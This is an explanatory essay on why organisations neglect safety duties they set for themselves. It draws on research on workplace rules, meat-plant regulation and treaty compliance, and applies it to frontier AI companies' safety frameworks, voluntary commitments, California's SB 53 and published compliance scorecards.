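# Why organisations fail to carry out safety obligations they administer themselves, and what raises compliance

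## What a self-administered obligation is

A self-administered obligation is a duty, voluntary or legal, whose holder decides how to meet it and judges whether it has succeeded. Such duties are used when people want an organisation to behave safely but no outsider knows its work well enough to tell it exactly what to do. Governments report on their own progress under environmental treaties, meat packers write their own hygiene plans, and chemical plant operators analyse their own hazards. Since 2023, frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have written their own policies for preventing those models from causing a catastrophe. Organisations carry out some of these duties faithfully and neglect others, and most of the research on why comes from outside AI.

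California, for example, has required every employer since July 1991 to have a written accident-prevention plan and carry it out. The regulation, the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, requires a furniture maker to name the person in charge, inspect on a schedule and whenever new equipment brings a new hazard, correct any hazards it finds, train its workers, and keep the inspection records for at least a year. But the regulation doesn't specify how often to hold the scheduled inspections, and it requires corrections "in a timely manner based on the severity of the hazard". The furniture maker therefore decides how often to inspect, how severe a hazard such as an oily patch of floor is, and how long the correction can wait.

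The AI case has much the same structure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) puts its main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million whose models take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how the company will assess and reduce severe risks from its models. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger stated safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds, excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training who want to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under SB 53 the company chooses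 the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it.

### Three forms

The loosest form is the voluntary pledge. A company announces that it will do something, and if it fails to, it risks damage to its reputation but not a fine.

A law can also make a company's self-written policy binding by penalising the company for breaking it. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

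The third form, management-based regulation, is older and has its own research literature. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, defined it by the stage at which the government intervenes. A technology standard prescribes what a firm does, such as fitting a particular filter, while a performance standard prescribes the result, such as a maximum level of emissions. Management-based regulation intervenes earlier, at the planning stage, by requiring the firm to study its own hazards and write its own internal rules, usually with a duty to follow them. Their examples include the American rules for meat and poultry plants. Each plant has to trace its production process, find the points at which it can control contamination, set its own limit for each point, monitor the limits, and state in advance what it will do when a reading exceeds one. Government inspectors may read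 the plan and the records, take their own samples, and find the plant in violation if the plan falls short of the requirements.

SB 53 would count as a loose form of management-based regulation under that definition. The meat rules spell out the steps of the analysis. SB 53 lists ten topics, from cybersecurity to the company's internal use of its own models, and requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each, but sets no standard for how good the approach must be.

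### From promise to practice

Between taking on a duty and making anything safer lie several steps, and an organisation can fail at any of them.

| Step | The factory | The AI company | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | Comes under the law when it hires its first worker | Signs a pledge, or grows past a law's size limits | The riskiest firms stay outside |
| Writing the rule | Drafts the accident-prevention plan | Drafts the framework and sets thresholds | The text permits whatever the firm already does |
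| Resourcing | Gives a safety manager time, money and authority | Hires evaluators and sets aside computing power for tests | Nobody has the hours or the tools |
| Acting | Inspects the floor and fixes hazards | Tests models and adds safeguards before release | A deadline wins |
| Recording | Logs inspections and repairs | Publishes a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model | The record is late, thin or untrue |
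| Keeping it up | Inspects again next quarter and updates the plan for new machines | Repeats the tests on each new model and revises the framework | The routine lapses, or revisions weaken it |

Outsiders can usually see the signature, the text of the obligation and any records the organisation publishes, but not the staffing or the daily work. This allows what organisation researchers call decoupling, in which a firm formally adopts a policy without changing its daily practice.

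Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, studied California's workplace rule by comparing injury rates with inspection records. According to Safety+Health's *California's IIPP reduces injuries among cited employers*, a trade-magazine report on the study, injury rates fell by at least 20 percent in the two years after inspectors cited employers for breaking specific provisions of the rule, and not merely for lacking a written plan. Inspectors found such violations in only 5 percent of inspections. RAND attributed the rule's limited impact to inspectors who checked only that a written plan existed. Cited employers are not a random sample, so some of the fall may have other causes, and the researchers could not determine the rule's effect on injuries across the state.

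### Compliance, follow-through, depth and effect

Compliance is conduct that matches what the text of an obligation requires. Crossen (2003), in *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the Compliance Continuum*, notes that the text may require a procedure, such as filing a report, or a substantive result, such as controlling an activity. Crossen adds that some scholars also count compliance with the spirit of the agreement, which is much harder to measure.

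Follow-through means doing, over time, what the organisation promised when it took on the obligation. It can differ from compliance when the rule can change. SB 53 allows a company to alter its framework so long as it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change. If a company promised a difficult test, found it inconvenient and deleted it from the framework before the next release, it could be in full compliance without having followed through.

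Depth is how far an obligation requires its holder to depart from what it would have done anyway. Crossen takes the idea from the political scientist George Downs and colleagues, who applied it to treaties. AI frameworks plainly differ in what they demand. Of the twelve that METR compared in March 2025, nine had capability thresholds, eight had conditions for halting deployment of a model, and seven had conditions for halting its development. (A halting condition that the company never expects to meet may add little depth, so counts like these are only a rough guide.)

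One organisation can comply less than another with its own obligations and still improve safety more. Suppose one factory promises to inspect its presses once a year, as it always has, and does so. It complies perfectly, but the promise has changed nothing. A second factory, which used to take three weeks to fix a reported hazard, promises to fix every one within a day and takes three days on average. It breaks its own rule most of the time, but its workers are much safer than before.

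Effect is also the hardest of the four to observe. Crossen describes scholars who would like to know whether a treaty solved the underlying problem, but who ask instead whether it changed anyone's behaviour, because so many other things influence the problem. A factory can count injuries, but an AI company trying to prevent a rare catastrophe has no comparable figure to track, and a year without a disaster is little evidence of how good its safeguards were.

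### Two explanations of failure

Scholars of international law have argued longest about why parties break obligations that are hard to enforce, and two of their answers recur in every field where organisations police themselves.

The managerial school starts from *On compliance* (1993), an article on treaties by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. In this view, states mostly intend to keep their agreements. When they fall short, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity (staff, money, knowledge, time and measuring methods), and the lag between a promise and the social or economic changes needed to fulfil it. The remedy is to clarify the text and give the struggling party help and time; punishment does little for a party that does not know how to comply. In a factory, the equivalent causes would be a plan with the word "regular" but no stated frequency, a safety manager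 with no training, and a ventilation system that takes a year to install. Chayes and Chayes presented states' good intentions as an assumption. They argued that no empirical procedure can verify the general level of compliance with international agreements, so "states generally comply" and "states cheat whenever it suits them" are rival assumptions.

The enforcement school, which Crossen associates with Downs, holds that a party will break a promise when it gains more by cheating than by complying. The deeper the obligation, the more a party can gain by shirking, so deeper obligations need larger penalties. The school's main objection to its rival is that a good compliance record may only show that the promises were shallow.

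Coglianese and Lazer put the incentive argument into a small model that fits self-administered duties well. A firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost C. If it plans, it learns M, its net gain or loss from carrying the plan out. The government can set an expected penalty P1 for not planning and another, P2, for planning and then not acting. Once it has a plan, the firm acts on it if M + P2 is greater than zero. Where M is positive, a duty to plan is enough, because the firm will act out of self-interest. Massachusetts relied on this when it required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to make them. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, though this is self-reported and some may have carried out only a few. Where M is negative, the firm also needs an outside incentive to act. Coglianese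 and Lazer thought the most likely case was also the hardest, in which a firm has too little reason either to plan properly or to act on its plan.

The model also implies that a penalty for breaking one's own plan can discourage honest planning. Suppose planning has a 10 percent chance of revealing a saving worth $1 million. Its expected value is $100,000, and a firm will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10 percent chance that planning reveals a measure that benefits only the public, which the regulator will then force the firm to take at a cost of $2 million, the expected value drops to minus $100,000 and the firm would rather not plan. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a duty to implement needs at least some planning requirements alongside it, if only to make the planning transparent.

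More than one school's explanation can apply to the same company. An AI company, for example, may lack a reliable test for a dangerous ability and also stand to lose a month's lead by waiting for one.

### The AI instruments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to test their models for safety before release, with outside experts taking part. The first safety framework dates from September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks. By March 2025, METR had recorded four more signers and listed twelve companies with a framework. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025, and described most risk management in the industry as still voluntary.

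The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, falls between a pledge and a law. Companies choose whether to sign it, but signatories use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

American states then began to turn the frameworks into legal duties. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. From January 1, 2027, it will require large developers to implement, publish and adhere to their frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Another firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), says a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules.

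Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 with a law that goes further than either. It requires developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors will check each company against the company's own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties don't begin until January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In December 2026, SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws in force.

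### Why governments left the content to companies

California had considered a stricter bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in the ability to shut a model down and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a July 2025 draft of the successor bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill a "light-touch approach" and noted that it prescribed no particular standards for the companies' plans.

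In its SB 53 findings, the legislature cites industry expertise and a "rapidly evolving" frontier as reasons for this approach. It also found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, which gave the state texts to build on, though not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives a similar account, in which companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so the state lets them design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and uses what it learns to make better policy later.

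Coglianese and Lazer, writing two decades earlier about meat and chemicals, thought management-based regulation made most sense in situations much like this one. A performance standard needs a result that the government can measure, and nobody can yet measure the chance that a given model will contribute to a mass-casualty attack. A technology standard needs similar firms and stable methods. Where neither standard is workable, a regulator has to rely mainly on the firm's better knowledge. Managers may also find rules they wrote themselves more reasonable, and so follow them more readily.

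But a firm that knows more than its regulator can also conceal more, and Coglianese and Lazer argued that the approach succeeds only if the government can detect and punish neglect. They cited a 2002 finding by the US General Accounting Office that inspectors enforcing the meat rules typically lacked the expertise to judge plants' plans, even though the Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every plant under its jurisdiction. SB 53 gives California reports and a right to sue, but it doesn't place inspectors inside AI companies.

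## How much of what AI companies promised has been done

Outsiders have to judge whether AI companies keep their safety promises mostly from what the companies publish. On that evidence, sixteen companies had by the end of 2024 done a little over half of what they promised the White House, and twelve of twenty had published the safety framework they promised in Seoul. Most of the frameworks commit the companies to fairly little. These counts can't show how much the companies do in private, which is largely unknown.

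### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, made the most detailed count. Seven companies signed the eight commitments in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signers promised to:

- attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming)
- share information about risks with governments and each other
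- protect their model weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated audio and images
- publish reports on what their models can and can't do
- research risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change

The researchers divided this text into 30 indicators, each a phrase taken from the commitments, and gave every company a 1 or a 0 on each. Two of them independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. They accepted only documents the company itself released by December 31, 2024, so leaks and press reports didn't count.

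The average score was 53.3 percent in the results section of the published paper, 54 percent in the abstract and 52 percent on the journal's web page. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent, though Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' ordinary business practices fitted the commitments better.

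Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The companies averaged 17 percent, and 11 of them scored zero. The same paper also reports an average of 22.9 percent. The difference seems to come from Palantir, a data-analysis company that the researchers did not consider a frontier developer. Their table gives Palantir full marks by default, but their text lists it among the zeros.

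Default marks matter more on AI-generated content, where the average score was 92.2 percent. Eight of the sixteen companies received full marks because they had no flagship model that produced audio or images, and so had nothing to label. Excluding every default mark leaves 444 indicators, of which the companies satisfied 220, just under half.

### From a sentence to a score

As part of the commitment on model weights, for example, the companies promised "a robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to catch employees who might steal or leak the weights. To earn the point for this indicator, a company had to show publicly that it ran such a programme for its models or AI services.

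Anthropic's published scaling policy indicated that it had an insider-risk programme, so it scored 1. Meta had announced that it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it had started, so it scored 0. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce offer related security services to their customers, but none had clearly disclosed using them to protect its own models, so all three scored 0. OpenAI also scored 0. The source listed for its score is an article titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", which suggests that OpenAI may have been building such a programme, but a press report was not enough for a point. Including Palantir, which received its point by default, two of the sixteen companies passed.

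Anthropic also earned the point for securing its weights against hackers. It did not earn the point for restricting access to them, because its policy described access controls without mentioning weights specifically. It scored two out of three points on the commitment, or 66.7 percent, and each point was worth 3.3 percentage points of its overall score.

The researchers count silence as failure because they can't tell a company with a secret programme from one with none. They argue that the commitments were public and prominent, and that a company can raise its score by publishing more. This is a fair way to judge whether companies have accounted for their promises, but a poor way to estimate how many have insider-threat programmes. Only the sixth of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Companies may also have good reason to keep quiet about their security, as Wang and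 colleagues accept.

A mark of 1 doesn't prove much either. Anthropic got its mark because a policy document mentioned a programme, and nobody checked whether the programme would detect theft.

### The Seoul promise

The promise to publish a safety framework was easier to check. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve companies that published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It lists six that had promised one but not published it: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung Electronics also signed but are on neither list. By that count, twelve of the twenty signatories, or 60 percent, published a framework, though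 not all of them did so on time. xAI published the final version of its framework in August 2025.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers seven Seoul signers, and two of them, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), had still published no framework by the summer of 2026, two years after promising one. Of the five that had, the index lists Anthropic and Meta as having put most of their frameworks into operation, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. These listings are the nearest thing to a measure of whether companies carry out their frameworks, but they rely at least partly on self-reporting, since Anthropic's status comes from its answer to the institute's survey.

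### What the frameworks commit the companies to

A company can publish a framework that contains little of substance. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored the text of all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They based the criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most harm it is willing to accept, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological risks or a sum of money for cyberattacks. Frameworks score between 0 and 100 percent on each criterion, and wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

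The median framework scored 18 percent. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. No company reached 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in so young a field. Their more telling figure is 54 percent, which is what a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. The typical framework could therefore triple its score using only commitments that some competitor has already made. (SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 percent, as the paper discloses.)

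SaferAI's scores describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025. Anthropic's score, for instance, is for a May 2025 version that the company replaced in February 2026. Unlike the White House count, the scores measure how much a company promised and how clearly, so a company with a low score could still be following its framework in full.

### The position in 2026

The most recent broad assessment comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F, with each expert grading the areas they knew best.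 They used absolute standards, but each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3.

No company earned more than a C+. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta scored 1.32, Z.ai 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, while xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed. Existential safety was the weakest area, with six of the nine companies receiving an F.

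These grades can't be read as compliance rates, because several indicators measure things that the companies never promised, such as whether they answered the institute's survey or endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so DeepSeek's F for its missing safety framework doesn't show that it broke a promise.

The three studies can still be set side by side for the companies that appear in at least two of them.

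| Company | White House commitments with public evidence, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Strength of the written framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall safety grade out of 4.3, mid-2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not covered |
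| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not covered |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | not covered |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | not covered |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | 0.65 |

OpenAI and Anthropic lead in every column, which is some evidence that the studies are measuring a real difference between companies. The order of the other companies depends on what each study measures. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind on the text of its framework, where Stelling and colleagues credit it with more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release. It scores much lower than Google DeepMind when the evidence also includes research, testing and harm to users.

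### Disclosure and conduct

All three studies rely mainly on documents that the companies wrote. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It doesn't try to assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they so rarely disclose it. Wang and colleagues scored non-disclosure as zero, so the 17 percent reflects how little companies say about protecting their weights, not necessarily how careless they are with them.

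A company with good private practices and a sparse framework will score too low, and one that ignores an impressive framework will score too high. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework promised to share evaluation results. Mistral has no published framework, but it may have written one that the public can't see, because it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires companies to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office.

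The strictness of the criteria also varies from item to item. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point for a detailed external red-teaming regime by taking part in a public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. But none of the sixteen companies earned the point for helping citizens to understand AI, partly because an initiative had to cover AI's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact. OpenAI got no credit for the $2 million AI education fund it had set up with Microsoft, because the fund was judged to cover only capabilities.

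The Future of Life Institute comes closest to measuring what companies do, because it uses test results, press investigations and recorded incidents as well as company documents. Its reviewers compared whistleblowing policies with practice and found that the two did not match at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, for example, but the company was enforcing an agreement that barred criticism of it. Organisation researchers call this gap between policy and practice "decoupling", and neither of the other studies would detect it.

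The institute's reviewers concluded that almost no company has its safety evaluations checked by a genuinely independent party, although outside review would be the obvious remedy.

### What the companies say

Eight of the companies that signed the White House commitments have published accounts of how they kept them, and Wang and colleagues rejected some of the claims. Meta counted its public documents about its models as sharing information on risks, but the researchers gave credit only for information that went beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited a programme that pays outsiders to find security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

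The first disagreement is partly about what the promise meant. The White House text commits companies to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments", which doesn't exclude sharing by publication. Wang and colleagues themselves criticise the commitments for not defining what would satisfy them. They suggest that other companies could copy the format of Anthropic's web page, which lists the actions the company has taken on each commitment, but they note that such a list doesn't prove the commitments were met.

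Five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Some answers include information missing from the companies' public documents. OpenAI, for instance, reported that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

### Which promises companies keep

The cleanest test is the sixth White House commitment, the promise to publish reports on models. Here silence is failure on any reading, because publication is the thing promised. The average was 64 percent, but it hides a steep slope. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, and fifteen reported uses for which the models were unsuitable or forbidden. Twelve reported the models' limitations. Only five published the required safety evaluations, and only five published the results of adversarial testing, in which testers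 try to make a model misbehave. (Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia did publish some safety evaluations, but lost the point because they left out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.)

Cost and commercial benefit explain the differences in compliance between these reports better than ease of observation does, because an outsider can check each report equally easily. A list of capabilities is close to advertising, and Wang and colleagues note that the market rewards it. Adversarial testing takes skilled work, and its results may embarrass the company.

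Eight of the sixteen companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who find flaws, which the researchers found surprising. This failure is harder to explain because such rewards are public by design and cost little compared with training a model. Companies may be reluctant for reasons other than money, since a reward scheme invites strangers to look for their mistakes.

Ease of observation may still affect whether companies keep the promises that outsiders can't see, such as insider-threat detection. These scores can't show whether it does, because a promise that is hard to observe gets a low score whether or not the company keeps it.

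The record since 2024 also suggests that companies are more likely to keep promises that demand little of them. Most Seoul signers have published a framework, which takes some staff time and commits them to little if they word it carefully. Keeping a promise to stop developing a model when it becomes too dangerous could lose a company its place in the market. The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

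## Who signs up, and why high compliance can mislead

A company that complies with a voluntary standard may have promised only what it was already doing. Suppose a trade body offers ten chemical plants a standard that requires them to test every safety valve once a year. Six already do this, and they sign because they don't have to change anything. The other four don't sign. A year later, an inspector finds that all six signers test their valves and none of the other four do.

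All six plants that signed the standard comply with it, and they look much safer than the rest. But these six were already testing their valves before the standard existed, and no other plant has started since, so the standard has changed nothing. The gap between signers and non-signers is entirely a selection effect, because it existed before anyone signed.

To measure what the standard achieved, the inspector would need to know what the signers would have done without it. In real cases nobody can observe that, so researchers must estimate it.

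### Why parties make easy promises

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, applied this reasoning to treaties. The managerial school had observed that states generally keep treaties with hardly any punishment, and took this as a sign that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues agreed that compliance was high but rejected that inference.

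They compared the managerial school to a school-board member who wants to know whether cutting the music budget did any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears equally few mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play. Unless she allows for the difficulty of the music, she can learn very little about the effect of the cuts by counting mistakes.

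States choose their treaties as orchestras choose their music, and the argument goes like this:

1. States write their own treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.
2. If nobody is going to enforce a treaty, they will tend to agree only to small departures from what they would have done anyway. The treaty will be shallow.
3. A state gains little by breaking a shallow treaty, so it complies even without a threat of punishment.
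4. A deeper treaty makes cheating more profitable, so it needs a larger threat.
5. A good record on shallow treaties is therefore no evidence that states would keep deep ones without enforcement.

Downs and colleagues illustrated the fourth step with a model of two countries that both start with tariffs of 100 percent. Each country gains if both cut their tariffs, but gains more if only the other one does. The only deterrent to cheating is retaliation, in which the other country abandons the deal for a time. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 percent. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and retaliation has to last longer. Even a threat to retaliate forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. This pattern matters more for the argument than the exact figures, which depend on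 the model's assumptions.

Several treaties fit this pattern. The SALT II arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers but left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, roughly what both sides were planning. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, which required them. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and its signers broke it repeatedly. For instance, it capped converted aircraft carriers at 33,000 tons, but the United States built two of nearly 36,000. When trade negotiators agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made retaliation against violators nearly automatic.

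Other treaties fit less well. Agreements at the end of the Cold War removed whole classes of missiles from Europe and cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent, with no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues conceded that deep, unenforced treaties exist, but doubted that these were as deep as they looked, because the Soviet state whose behaviour served as the baseline was disappearing. Their doubt is reasonable, but it shows a weakness in the idea of depth. Depth depends on a guess about what would have happened without the treaty, and a theorist can revise that guess when a case doesn't fit the theory.

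In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1998), Downs later looked for the link between depth and enforcement in a larger set of agreements, fifty environmental ones that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration. Ten specified sanctions, fines or enforcement in domestic courts or agencies, and five were too vague to classify. He and two colleagues scored each agreement for depth and for strength of enforcement. The correlation between the scores was 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

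This support is weaker than it sounds. Downs called the depth measure "admittedly crude", and it counts how much states changed their behaviour after signing, whatever the reason. If a cheap substitute for a pollutant happened to arrive the year after a treaty, the treaty would look deep. The correlation could also arise either because enforcement makes deep cooperation possible or because governments that care about a problem ask for both deep cooperation and enforcement. It does suggest that governments making demanding agreements tend to think enforcement is worth having.

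The first step of the argument, that officials avoid promises they expect to break, has better evidence. In *No False Promises*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2017) presented a hypothetical trade agreement to 95 American policy elites, including former members of Congress and senior trade officials. These elites were significantly less willing to join if their own country had a 50 percent chance of breaking the agreement later. This held with or without formal enforcement, so they may have been worried about something other than formal penalties, such as their country's reputation. But some governments are less scrupulous, and Hafner-Burton and colleagues give the example of Russia, which has joined eleven of eighteen global human rights treaties and openly violates them.

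### The dispute over Article VIII

Even if those who sign an agreement are the ones already willing to comply, signing might still make them more likely to comply later, when it becomes inconvenient. Political scientists have argued over how to detect this effect for Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty. A country that accepts Article VIII agrees to let people pay foreigners freely for trade and other current transactions. A government short of foreign currency may be tempted to break the agreement, perhaps by limiting how many dollars importers can buy. Countries choose whether to accept the article but can't formally withdraw afterwards.

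*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein 2005) used yearly data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signers restricted payments in 26 percent of the observations and non-signers in 76 percent, a gap of 50 percentage points. The political scientist Beth Simmons had analysed the same data in 2000, adjusting for measurable differences between countries such as economic growth and currency reserves. She found that signing made a country up to 27 points less likely to restrict payments, and argued that governments kept their word because breaking it would damage their reputation with investors.

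But Von Stein found that among countries that later signed, the share restricting payments fell from 70 percent to 31 percent in roughly the four years before they signed. In those years, they already behaved like countries that had signed. The IMF's own practice helps to explain this. Its staff usually pressed a country to remove its restrictions first and urged it to sign only once it had done so, so signing served more to certify past reforms than to promise future ones.

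Von Stein suspected that a hidden cause led countries both to sign and to restrict payments less. For example, a new government that believes in open markets will probably sign and also lift restrictions. No dataset records that belief, so an ordinary analysis attributes its effect to signing. To correct for this, she used a selection model. Roughly, the researcher uses measurable facts to estimate how likely each country was to sign. If countries that signed despite being unlikely to do so also restricted payments less than the facts would predict, the same hidden cause probably explains both. The researcher then estimates how strong this link is and removes its contribution from the apparent effect of signing.

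The link was strong among signers. After the correction, signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in its first year without restrictions, and made almost no difference after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mostly screened countries and did little to constrain them.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain governments. If governments expect consequences for breaking a treaty, only those that intend to comply will sign, so a treaty that constrains should also show evidence of screening. A sincere government can still face an unforeseen crisis, and may then try harder to avoid restrictions because it has signed. They added that reforms made before signing might themselves be an effect of the treaty, if governments were preparing to join. Von Stein had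 anticipated this last point. She noted that restrictions became somewhat more common again about two years after signing, which would be odd if governments were trying to build a reputation.

They also objected to von Stein's statistics. Her model assumes that the hidden influences follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, which nobody can check. When Simmons and Hopkins removed the selection correction from her model and changed nothing else, the estimated effect for countries one year past their last restriction rose only from 13 points to 16. Most of the difference between 27 and 13 therefore came from other choices, especially how each researcher allowed for the time since a country's last restriction. This also weakens the original estimate, because Simmons's model gives about 12 points when it treats time as von Stein's does.

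Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, which pairs each country that signed with one that didn't but was otherwise as similar as possible beforehand, and compares what the two did next. They had 66 signings and 1,634 six-year stretches in which a country had not signed. Most of those stretches were useless for comparison, since the estimated chance of signing averaged 43 percent for the actual signers and 2 percent for the rest. Each pair had to have the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and be close on many other measures, including signs of a government's commitment to open markets, such as membership of the world trade agreement. Between 42 and 47 of the signers had a good match, depending on how the researchers filled in missing data. In the year after signing, signers were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches.

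| Analysis | How it handles selection | Estimated drop in the chance of restricting payments |
|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison | Not at all | 50 points |
| Simmons, 2000 | Adjusts for measured differences | Up to 27 points |
| von Stein | Also models hidden differences | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Compares each signer with a similar non-signer | 24 points in the year after signing |

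Matching can't rule out a hidden cause either, as Simmons and Hopkins admit, because two countries that look alike in the data may have governments with different intentions. Their estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 43 points, which includes von Stein's estimate of 13. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both found that signing had some effect early on, and in both analyses at least half of the raw gap between signers and non-signers came from something other than signing.

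### When poor performers join for cover

In the Article VIII case, the countries that signed were those that found it easiest to comply. With firms, the worst performers can be the keenest to join. Suppose nobody checks whether the ten chemical plants test their valves. The four plants that never test them have the most to gain from joining, because a certificate would reassure neighbours and regulators who have good reason to worry. Economists call this adverse selection. The standard example is insurance, where the people keenest to buy a policy are often those most likely to claim on it.

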